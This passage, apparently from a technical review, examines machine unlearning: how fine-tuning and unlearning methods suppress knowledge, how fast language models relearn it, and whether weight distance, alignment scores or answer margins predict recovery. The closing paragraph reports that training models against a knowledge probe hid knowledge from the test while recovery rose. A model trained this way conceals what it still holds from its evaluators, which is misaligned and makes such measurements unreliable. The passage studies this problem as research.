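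With a learning rate ten times higher, the model would reach the same behaviour in a tenth of the steps, but its weights would undergo about 3.2 times as much random movement. Two models can therefore behave alike but differ in how much of the old knowledge they retain.

The same drift can destroy one piece of knowledge and preserve another. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) analysed a simple network that learns to reproduce its input. Noise slowly rotates its internal representations, but the output stays accurate because the layers change together. Representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly than those of rare ones. In the grammar, the network still handled the kept rules well at distances where it had lost the deleted ones, presumably because training continued to correct errors on the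 rules it still used.

### Holding the weights back or shrinking them

If drift destroys the representations, restraining it should preserve them. Luo and colleagues tested this by adding a pull towards the original weights at every step:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ0 − θ),

where λ sets its strength. In separate runs they used weight decay, which pulls towards zero instead:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ.

Each acts over about 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, for example, that is 100,000 steps.

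Neither changed how quickly the network stopped generating deleted rules, because it stopped long before they had much effect. The pull towards θ0 later stopped the distance from growing. When the pull was strong enough, the classifier could still read deleted rules from the activations almost perfectly at the end of the run, although the network hardly ever generated them. Suppressing a behaviour evidently requires only a small displacement, which is the first premise of the argument from closeness.

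Weight decay moved the network away from θ0 sooner and sped up the loss of the representations, provided the decay acted faster than the noise. This may help explain why image classifiers recovered less after longer fine-tuning with weight decay. However, that result did not include weight-space distances at each stage.

These are interventions, so they support a causal link better than measurements along an ordinary run do. But weight decay also shrinks whatever the weights store, so it does not isolate the effect of distance. And the experiments measured how well a classifier could read the representations, not how long relearning took.

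### Relearning from successive checkpoints

Luo and colleagues measured relearning by taking networks from different points in the fine-tuning and training them again on the full grammar. The relearning time for each level was the number of steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in the output, close to the normal 50%. They compared this with the time a network needed from random weights. They plotted the step counts for only one run, so the order of the counts is more informative than their exact sizes.

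At every level, relearning took longer the longer fine-tuning had lasted. The comparison with the randomly initialised network depended on the level.

| Rule level | After behaviour changed, before representations faded | From the latest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (starting symbol) | Faster than from random weights | Faster |
| 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 2 | Faster | Slower |
| 1 (tokens) | Slower | Slower |

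The early advantage was greatest at the highest levels, which are the hardest to learn from scratch. According to the scaling Luo and colleagues found in the original training, levels 2, 3 and 4 need about 36, 216 and 1,296 times as much data as level 1. A network that still has the representations avoids most of this work. At level 1 there is almost no work to avoid, because a random network learns it within very few steps, while the fine-tuned network must first undo its suppression.

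Slower relearning at the latest checkpoint does not mean that fine-tuning erased the rules more thoroughly than retraining would. A retrained model, trained from scratch on only the kept rules, would also have learned to give the deleted rules a very low probability. It too would have to undo this, but it would already know the kept rules. The random network has learned neither the low probabilities nor the kept rules, so comparing against it cannot show how much faster the fine-tuned model relearns than a retrained model would.

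Jain, Kirk and colleagues ran an earlier grammar experiment with a closer control in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They trained a model to count one letter in a string, fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count another, and then trained it on the first again. The model relearned the first skill within 100 to 1,000 steps if its original training had included enough practice on the second letter, and after about 3,000 if it had not. The control, a model that had originally learned to count only the second letter, needed 4,500 steps. Removing 5 to 15 neurons could also restore much of the skill, so fine-tuning had apparently added a small "wrapper" around it. The skill might have been harder to restore after much longer fine-tuning.

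In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, relearning time began to rise while the classifier could still detect the deleted rules almost perfectly, so lost representations cannot explain the whole increase. The probability of generating deleted rules was still falling, and a lower probability takes longer to restore. If it falls from 1% to 0.01%, its natural logarithm doubles in magnitude, from −4.6 to −9.2. If relearning raises that logarithm in steps of roughly fixed size, recovery might take about twice as long even with every representation intact.

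Distance, training time and the depth of suppression all increase together in this run, so any of them would appear to predict relearning time. Comparing learning rates could help separate them. Late in training, a network with a learning rate of 0.0001 takes nine times as many steps to get as far from the original as one with a rate of 0.0003. At that point, its ηt, which governs suppression, is three times as large. If distance determines relearning time, the two should relearn equally fast. Another useful test would be to measure relearning from the runs that stopped suppressing unlikely tokens, because their weights should keep drifting without the suppression getting much deeper. Luo and colleagues report neither comparison.

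### Forgetting and relearning French

Luo and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in natural language. They trained a model with about 34 million weights on passages that mixed English and French sentences, and then fine-tuned it on English alone. French had almost disappeared from its output well before step 100 of fine-tuning.

One test of the model's representations compared its activations on coherent sentences with its activations on the same sentences with their words shuffled. If the two are very similar, the model no longer captures much of the sentence's meaning. For French, the similarity rose sharply only after about 100 steps of fine-tuning. Until then, a relevant French context helped the model predict an English sentence about as much as an English context did. By the end of fine-tuning, the French context gave almost no help.

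To test relearning, they returned models from steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 to the mixed-language data. The model from step 100 regained French almost immediately. From step 1,000 onwards, relearning took much longer, nearly as long as for a control model, which counts as a true retrained model because it had never trained on French. The control still learned French faster than a random network, so some of any fine-tuned model's speed comes from knowing English. A second experiment, with English and Turkish, showed the same two stages in output and representations.

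The comparison with the control doesn't rule out remaining traces of French. An advantage as small as that of the speech models in *Lost but not erased* could be hard to see on a plot of learning curves. In those models, traces of the lost language were mainly in the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound. Replacing those layers with ones from a model that had never learned the language shrank the advantage most. The traces stopped fading after about 15,000 training steps in the new language, although the learning rate stayed constant. Training on one language may preserve features it shares with another, in which case further drift need not erase everything.

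It is also unclear whether noise caused the loss of French. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the learning-rate test on this model, and the rate at which it moved away from the original changed only slightly around step 100. At their learning rate, 1,000 steps of noise would move a typical weight by about 0.002, whereas a steady gradient could move it by up to 0.06. The English text also contained new material, so learning it could have overwritten French directly. Weight decay is a less likely cause, because at the setting used it would have needed about 170,000 steps to take full effect, and models trained without it showed the same separation between behaviour and representations.

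Tests on larger models gave weaker support. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use only certain formatting styles, and saw the two timescales only in limited cases.

### Drift and deliberate unlearning

Luo and colleagues suggest that unlearned language models whose knowledge returns easily are between the two timescales, with changed behaviour but largely intact representations. This is plausible for a short unlearning run, because random drift would have had little time to destroy anything. After 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, noise would have moved a typical weight by only about 0.0002, while a steady gradient could have moved it by up to 0.004.

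Unlearning probably causes most of an unlearned model's displacement by deliberately pushing the weights, whereas accumulated noise caused much of the late displacement in the grammar. Some unlearning methods, such as RMU, also target representations directly, which narrow fine-tuning does not. They might destroy knowledge while moving the weights only a short distance, or move the weights far along directions that relearning quickly reverses. The relationship between distance and relearning time in the grammar may therefore not hold for these methods.

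Retain data could slow the loss of representations further. In the image classifiers tested in *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), replaying a small number of old examples kept the internal features of earlier tasks separable, but preserving the correct outputs took many more. A retain set could have a similar effect if it uses the same features as the forgotten material.

Weight Distortion, which adds noise to the weights and resisted relearning well in image classifiers, is the unlearning method most like drift. At a learning rate of 0.0001, accumulated noise would take about 40,000 steps to move a typical weight as far as Weight Distortion does at once.

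## Whether distance predicts recovery in language models

The image-classifier experiments linked distance to recovery but left open whether distance can rank unlearning methods on a language model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested this in *Distance Is Not Enough* (August 2026). They measured how far each unlearned model had moved, trained it further, and recorded how much of the forgotten text came back.

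### Thirty unlearned models

The main experiments use TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, and Llama models with one and three billion weights. The experimenters used five methods to make each model forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which gave 30 unlearned models. Gradient difference, NPO and RMU change the weights by gradient steps. The other two methods prune the model, meaning they set some weights to zero. Selective Pruning, the older of the two, removes neurons that are more active on forgotten text than on retained text. Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), the experimenters' own method, removes individual weights. The experimenters also tried gradient ascent but left it out of the correlations because several of its models had collapsed.

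They then fine-tuned every unlearned model for one epoch on the retain set, the forget set or both. The measure of forgetting was extraction strength,

ES = 1 − k/|y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the correct answer and k is the smallest number of opening tokens the model must see before it completes the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.25. Recovery is the rise in this score during relearning.

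These are the results for the smaller model, averaged over the three forget-set sizes. Utility is a combined score for performance on material the model should keep.

| Method | Distance | Utility after unlearning | Recovery, retain set | Recovery, forget set | Recovery, both | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 3.0 | 0.596 | −0.001 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Gradient difference | 0.569 | 0.498 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.318 | 0.198 |
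| NPO | 0.748 | 0.487 | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.205 | 0.122 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.561 | 0.307 | 0.315 | 0.637 | 0.420 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.486 | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| FRP | 111.5 | 0.384 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

The NPO and RMU models ended up almost equally far from the original model, at distances of 0.748 and 0.769, but the RMU model recovered more than three times as much. The FRP model stayed closer to the original than the Selective Pruning model and also recovered less.

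The three gradient-based methods moved the weights at most about a quarter as far as retraining did, so the first premise of the argument from closeness holds for them. The pruned models are nearly forty times farther from the original than the retrained model is. A model evidently doesn't need to be that far away to resist relearning, since the retrained model resists it too, although that model had no knowledge of these authors to recover.

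### Where the correlation comes from

Chen and colleagues calculated rank correlations with recovery after training on both sets. The table compares the results for distance and for their alternative, an alignment score that measures which weights changed. A correlation of −1 would mean that models scoring higher on a measure always recover less, and zero would mean no relationship.

| Models | Distance, all methods | Distance, without FRP | Alignment score, all methods | Alignment score, without FRP |
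|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion weights | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both sizes | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

Even the weak correlation for distance depends on the gap between pruned models and the rest. Among the 30 models, the gradient-based ones moved at most 3.1 and the pruned ones at least 111. For the nine gradient-based models at each size, the published figures give a correlation between distance and recovery of +0.25 for the smaller Llama and +0.52 for the larger, so the models that moved farther tended to recover more.

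The size of the forget set helps explain the reversed sign. When gradient difference removed 2, 10 and 20 authors from the smaller model, the distances were 0.31, 0.61 and 0.77, and recovery was 0.17, 0.35 and 0.43. Removing more authors increased the distance, but it also suppressed their answers more thoroughly, so there was more to regain.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for changes inside a model. Among 11 unlearned versions of an eight-billion-weight Llama, those with larger internal changes specific to the forgotten material tended to recover more on WMDP (rank correlation 0.65). Versions that had barely changed had almost nothing to recover, and versions with large changes on general text had collapsed and also recovered little. Low recovery therefore indicates resistance only if the model had first forgotten something and still works.

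### Weights that retained data cannot move

The alignment score starts from the inputs to each weight. For weight W_ij, which multiplies input j of a layer, let f_j and r_j be the average sizes of that input on forgotten and retained text. The score uses two measures of the weight's importance,

F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / (r_j + ε) and R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / (f_j + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. F is large for weights that matter more for forgotten text, and R for weights that matter more for retained text. With D_ij as the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the score is

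cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where each cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers match in their proportions.

Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first has an average input of 4 on forgotten text and 1 on retained text, and the second has the reverse. Changing only the first weight by 1 moves the model a distance of 1 and gives a score of about 0.94. Changing both weights by 1 moves the model farther, a distance of 1.41, but gives a score of zero.

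A layer's output i is Σ_j W_ij x_j, so the gradient for one weight is

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂output_i) · x_j.

If input x_j is zero on every retained text, the gradient for any weight that multiplies x_j is also zero, so training on those texts cannot restore that weight. More generally, relearning moves the weights back towards the original model only in directions that affect the loss on the relearning data.

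The argument has limits, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge some of them. Nearly every weight matters somewhat for both kinds of text, so the gradient is usually small rather than zero. Adam rescales small gradients, which weakens the protection further. Training can also change the inputs by changing earlier layers, or restore the answer through other weights. If the relearning data includes forgotten text, the inputs become active again.

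FRP applies the same idea to unlearning. It ranks the weights in each row of a feed-forward layer's matrices by

rank(F_ij) − β · rank(R_ij) + λ · rank(|W_ij|),

and sets the top few per cent, usually 3%, to zero. The number β controls how strongly the method protects weights that retained text needs, and λ favours large weights, whose removal has more effect.

### Placement or size

The alignment score separates pruned models from gradient-based ones but poorly predicts how much each gradient-based model recovers. The paper multiplies the score by 100, and on that scale every gradient-based model scores between −0.002 and 0.016, while the pruned ones range from about 0.2 to 5.8. Across the nine gradient-based models at each size, the published scores correlate with recovery at about +0.3 for the smaller Llama and −0.1 for the larger. For example, RMU recovers much more than NPO, which the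 scores would not have predicted.

The reported correlation of −0.92 is also hard to reproduce. The scores and recoveries published for the 15 smaller models give about −0.66, and rounding of the scores can't explain the whole difference. The result depends on how the score measures importance. Replacing the activation-based measure with other standard ones gave correlations from −0.84 to +0.57 on the same 15 models. Choosing the measure that did best on those models could exaggerate how well it predicts recovery in new ones.

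Comparing the two pruning methods is a better test of whether placement matters, because both make large changes to a small share of the weights. In one pair of models that had each unlearned 20 authors, FRP did better on every measure, even though its distance was shorter.

| Measure | FRP, 1% of weights | Selective Pruning, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 77.8 | 120.1 |
| Utility after unlearning | 0.520 | 0.499 |
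| Extraction strength after unlearning | 0.107 | 0.131 |
| Recovery from the retain set | 0.041 | 0.069 |

Neither weaker unlearning nor greater damage explains FRP's advantage in this pair. The pair is a counterexample to the claim that the more distant of two models recovers less, though it comes from one run of each method.

How far individual weights moved may also explain the much larger gap between pruned and gradient-based models. Pruning 3% of the smaller Llama's feed-forward weights changes about 24 million of them. A distance of 111 spread over these is about 0.023 per weight, which Adam would need about 2,300 steps to reverse at the relearning rate of 10⁻⁵. NPO's distance of 0.75, spread over 1.2 billion weights, is only about 0.00002 per weight, or two steps. One epoch on all 4,000 TOFU questions takes 125 steps at 32 questions per step, which is more than enough to reverse NPO's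 changes but far too few to restore the pruned weights, whatever data the experimenters use.

A model's weights can move a long way without the model forgetting much. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the feed-forward weights of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which moved it a distance of 404, close to FRP's 443. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so relearning had almost nothing to restore. A predictor based on distance would still have rated this model as robust. The noisy model's alignment score was 0.39, far below FRP's 9.20 but above the RMU model's 0.19, even though the RMU model had forgotten some of the material.

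FRP's resistance to relearning came with a loss of general knowledge. In the same Qwen model, FRP lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%, and it lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 42.9%, still well above guessing. But lost utility does not explain all of FRP's advantage on TOFU. Among models that had forgotten 20 authors and had a utility of about 0.52, recovery was 0.304 for RMU and 0.156 for FRP.

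### The same models under other relearning runs

As in the classifier experiments, the same unlearned model recovered by different amounts on different data. With the three-billion-weight Llama and 20 forgotten authors, training on retained data alone raised extraction strength by similar amounts, 0.027 for NPO and 0.024 for RMU. Training on both the retained and forgotten data raised it by 0.339 for NPO and 0.776 for RMU, which made RMU look much less robust.

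Recovery also depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, one epoch of plain gradient descent recovered almost nothing from any method, while Adagrad, which adjusts the step for each weight, raised RMU's extraction strength from 0.035 to 0.597. With AdamW, doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ raised RMU's score after relearning from 0.047 to 0.461.

Most of these figures show how much a model recovers in one epoch, not how long recovery takes. One experiment followed relearning for longer in models that had forgotten 20 authors, using both sets.

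| Epochs of relearning | Retrained | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

RMU passes an extraction-strength threshold of 0.4 within one epoch, NPO at about five epochs, and FRP at about six. The FRP figure is interpolated between the last two rows. No distances are published for these RMU and NPO models, but in the main comparison NPO was 1.07 from the original model and FRP was 111. If the distances here are similar, moving about a hundred times as far as NPO delayed FRP's relearning by roughly one epoch.

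The same run suggests that FRP models don't recover by returning their weights to the original values. Ten epochs are about 1,250 steps at the batch size assumed above, enough for Adam to move each pruned weight only about halfway back. The model probably recovered the answers through a smaller change in its weights. Some of the recovery must be new learning, since the relearning data contained the answers and the retrained model also reached 0.365.

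### Agreement and conflict with the classifiers

In both the pruning study and that of Siddiqui and colleagues, large changes to the weights made forgotten material harder to recover and damaged other abilities. Within FRP, raising the share of pruned weights from 0.5% to 10% increased the smaller Llama's distance from the original from 61 to 178 and cut recovery from the retain set from 0.055 to 0.026. Utility fell from 0.544 to 0.143 over the same range, so distance and damage are as hard to separate here as in the classifiers.

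The classifier and language-model results conflict for models that stay close to their original weights. The classifiers whose weights moved least during unlearning recovered almost completely. Among the language models unlearned with gradient-based methods, recovery ranged from 0.07 to 0.78, and ranking the models by distance did not match their ranking by recovery. Part of the conflict may come from the scale of the weight changes. Weight Distortion, one of the most resistant classifier methods, moved a typical weight by 0.02, about a thousand times as far as NPO did in the smaller Llama. The gradient-based language models do not cover the range between these two distances, so these experiments cannot rule out that a much longer unlearning run of the same kind would give more resistance.

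The results on barriers also differ between classifiers and language models. The retrained classifier and some of the resistant ones each had a loss barrier between it and the original. Chen and colleagues found no barriers for 42 language models unlearned with the gradient-based methods or FRP, although FRP resisted relearning best. Only four models made by Selective Pruning had barriers, of 0.076 to 0.387. Their notation suggests that Chen and colleagues measured loss on the forget set, so the lack of barriers does not show that the models share a basin for retained material.

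### Displacement that can be undone

Distance includes every change to the weights, even those that contribute nothing to forgetting. Suppose unlearning moves a model by 1 in a direction that removes the target knowledge and by 3 in a perpendicular direction that only harms general ability. The distance is √10 ≈ 3.16. Reversing the second change would reduce it to 1 without restoring the target knowledge.

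In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) call reversible changes of this kind "recoverable drift". They looked for it by training unlearned models to behave more like the original on other material. With several methods, this reduced the change in the model's internal representations and left forgetting largely unchanged.

Their own method, PTP-U, makes this repair the second of two stages. The first edits the weights to weaken the target knowledge. The second minimises

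E[KL(P_θ0 ‖ P_θ)]

on unrelated contexts, where KL measures how much the unlearned model's predicted probabilities differ from the original's. It accepts an update only if every targeted fact stays below a fixed threshold. The quantity subject to the threshold is the average log-probability per token of the answer after a question about the fact, minus the same average after a matched question that doesn't ask for it. The threshold is the original model's value minus log 2.

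On an eight-billion-weight Llama, this had the following effect.

| Version | Average accuracy on WMDP | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 29.2% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| Both stages, without the threshold | 44.6% | 64.8% |

The repair regained more than half of the lost general knowledge without restoring the hazardous knowledge. Removing the threshold gained only one more point on MMLU and brought back much of what the model had forgotten, as we would expect from the pull towards the original model. In a separate test with 32 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the model trained with the threshold kept 70.2% of its forgetting quality, compared with 48.4% for the model trained without it.

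The experiments suggest that a single measure of distance combines necessary changes with incidental ones, so two models could be equally far from the original but have forgotten very different amounts. They don't establish this for weights, because Chen, Gong and colleagues measured changes in representations and outputs. Repair involves further training, which could bring a model's behaviour closer to the original's while moving its weights farther away. They also didn't report whether the model relearns faster after repair. Measuring both weight distance and relearning speed before and after repair would test whether the incidental changes had been slowing relearning.

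### The gap between right and wrong answers

A model returns a forgotten answer when the correct tokens become more probable than the alternatives. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, published in July, argue that the remaining gap largely determines how easily a model relearns. They define the answer margin as

m = log P(correct token) − log P(most probable wrong token),

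and measure it at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. If the correct token has a probability of 2% and the leading wrong one has 20%, the margin is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3. A positive margin means that the model's first choice is correct.

They measured this on TOFU for 14 unlearning methods and Llama models of three sizes. A retrained model with one billion weights had an average margin of −4.0 on the forgotten authors, so the leading wrong token was typically about 55 times as probable as the correct one. The 14 unlearned models of that size had average margins between −2.3 and −0.1. Across the three sizes, 41 of 42 unlearned models had a higher margin than the retrained model, and the exception had lost much of its general ability.

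Yin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Losses such as NPO's push down the probability of a correct token, but this push fades once the token has become improbable. Meanwhile, training on retained questions reinforces wording that the forgotten questions share, and about 44% of the two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set. The two effects balance before the margin falls to the retrained model's level. For methods whose push does not fade, such as gradient difference, Yin and colleagues assume that the retained data stop the margin from falling further.

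Relearning was tested by fine-tuning small add-on matrices on 20 forgotten questions and measuring how well the model's answers to other forgotten questions matched the correct text. The margin before relearning had rank correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 with this score for the three sizes, from smallest to largest. A positive correlation is expected, because a higher margin means the model has forgotten less.

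These figures combine ordinary unlearned models with versions that Yin and colleagues had treated to lower their margins, so a difference between the two groups could inflate them, as it did for distance. But the relationship also holds within each group. In the published results for the smallest Llama, the figure is about 0.60 among the 14 untreated models and 0.74 among the 14 treated models. The margin is less informative for news articles in MUSE, where 11 of 13 unlearned models were already within about 1.1 of the retrained model.

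The account also has a mathematical link to distance. If G is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere in the region that relearning can reach, then, leaving aside small correction terms,

rise in margin ≤ G × length of the path through weight space.

Raising the margin by g therefore takes a path of length at least g/G. If the original model lies in that region, its higher margin means that it must also be at least g/G away. An unlearned model with a low margin and a gentle slope must be far from the original, but a distant model need not have a low margin. Models at the same total distance from the original can relearn quickly or slowly.

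The slope varied greatly in practice. Yin and colleagues tracked relearning in three of the treated models, which had first been unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model on softened versions of its own predictions.

| Original unlearning method | Path length during relearning | Rise in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 3.8 | 102.0 |
| NPO | 4.5 | 7.2 |
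| UNDIAL | 4.1 | 1.0 |

Weight changes of nearly equal size changed the margin by amounts that differed a hundredfold. The upper limits on the margin's rise were 47 to 124 times higher than the actual rises, too loose to predict a relearning time. The margin doesn't fully determine recovery either. The gradient-difference model's margin rose the most, but its answers afterwards matched the forgotten text less closely than the UNDIAL model's (0.158 against 0.282).

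The treatment reduced the average text-match score after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18. But it also pushed the smallest models' margins about 31 below the retrained model's on average, which is extreme over-unlearning, and reduced average utility from 0.27 to 0.11. Lowering the margin does not necessarily erase knowledge, so part of the resistance to relearning may come from deeper suppression, as with the artificial grammar.

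In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge that remains inside a model after disappearing from its output. To compute their score, J-Access, they translated a model's intermediate activations into words and checked whether a forgotten author's name was among the ten most strongly indicated tokens. They scored 398 public models unlearned on TOFU and measured relearning time for a subset, defined as the first step at which the average probability of held-out answers reached half its original level. The correlation between score and relearning time was −0.70, so models with more accessible knowledge tended to recover sooner.

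This is closer to the original question than recovery after a fixed epoch. The score does not use weight distance, and it did not predict which facts would return. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower the score directly, the score fell but recovery after relearning increased. The training had hidden the knowledge from the test, which could happen with any predictor that developers use as a training target.
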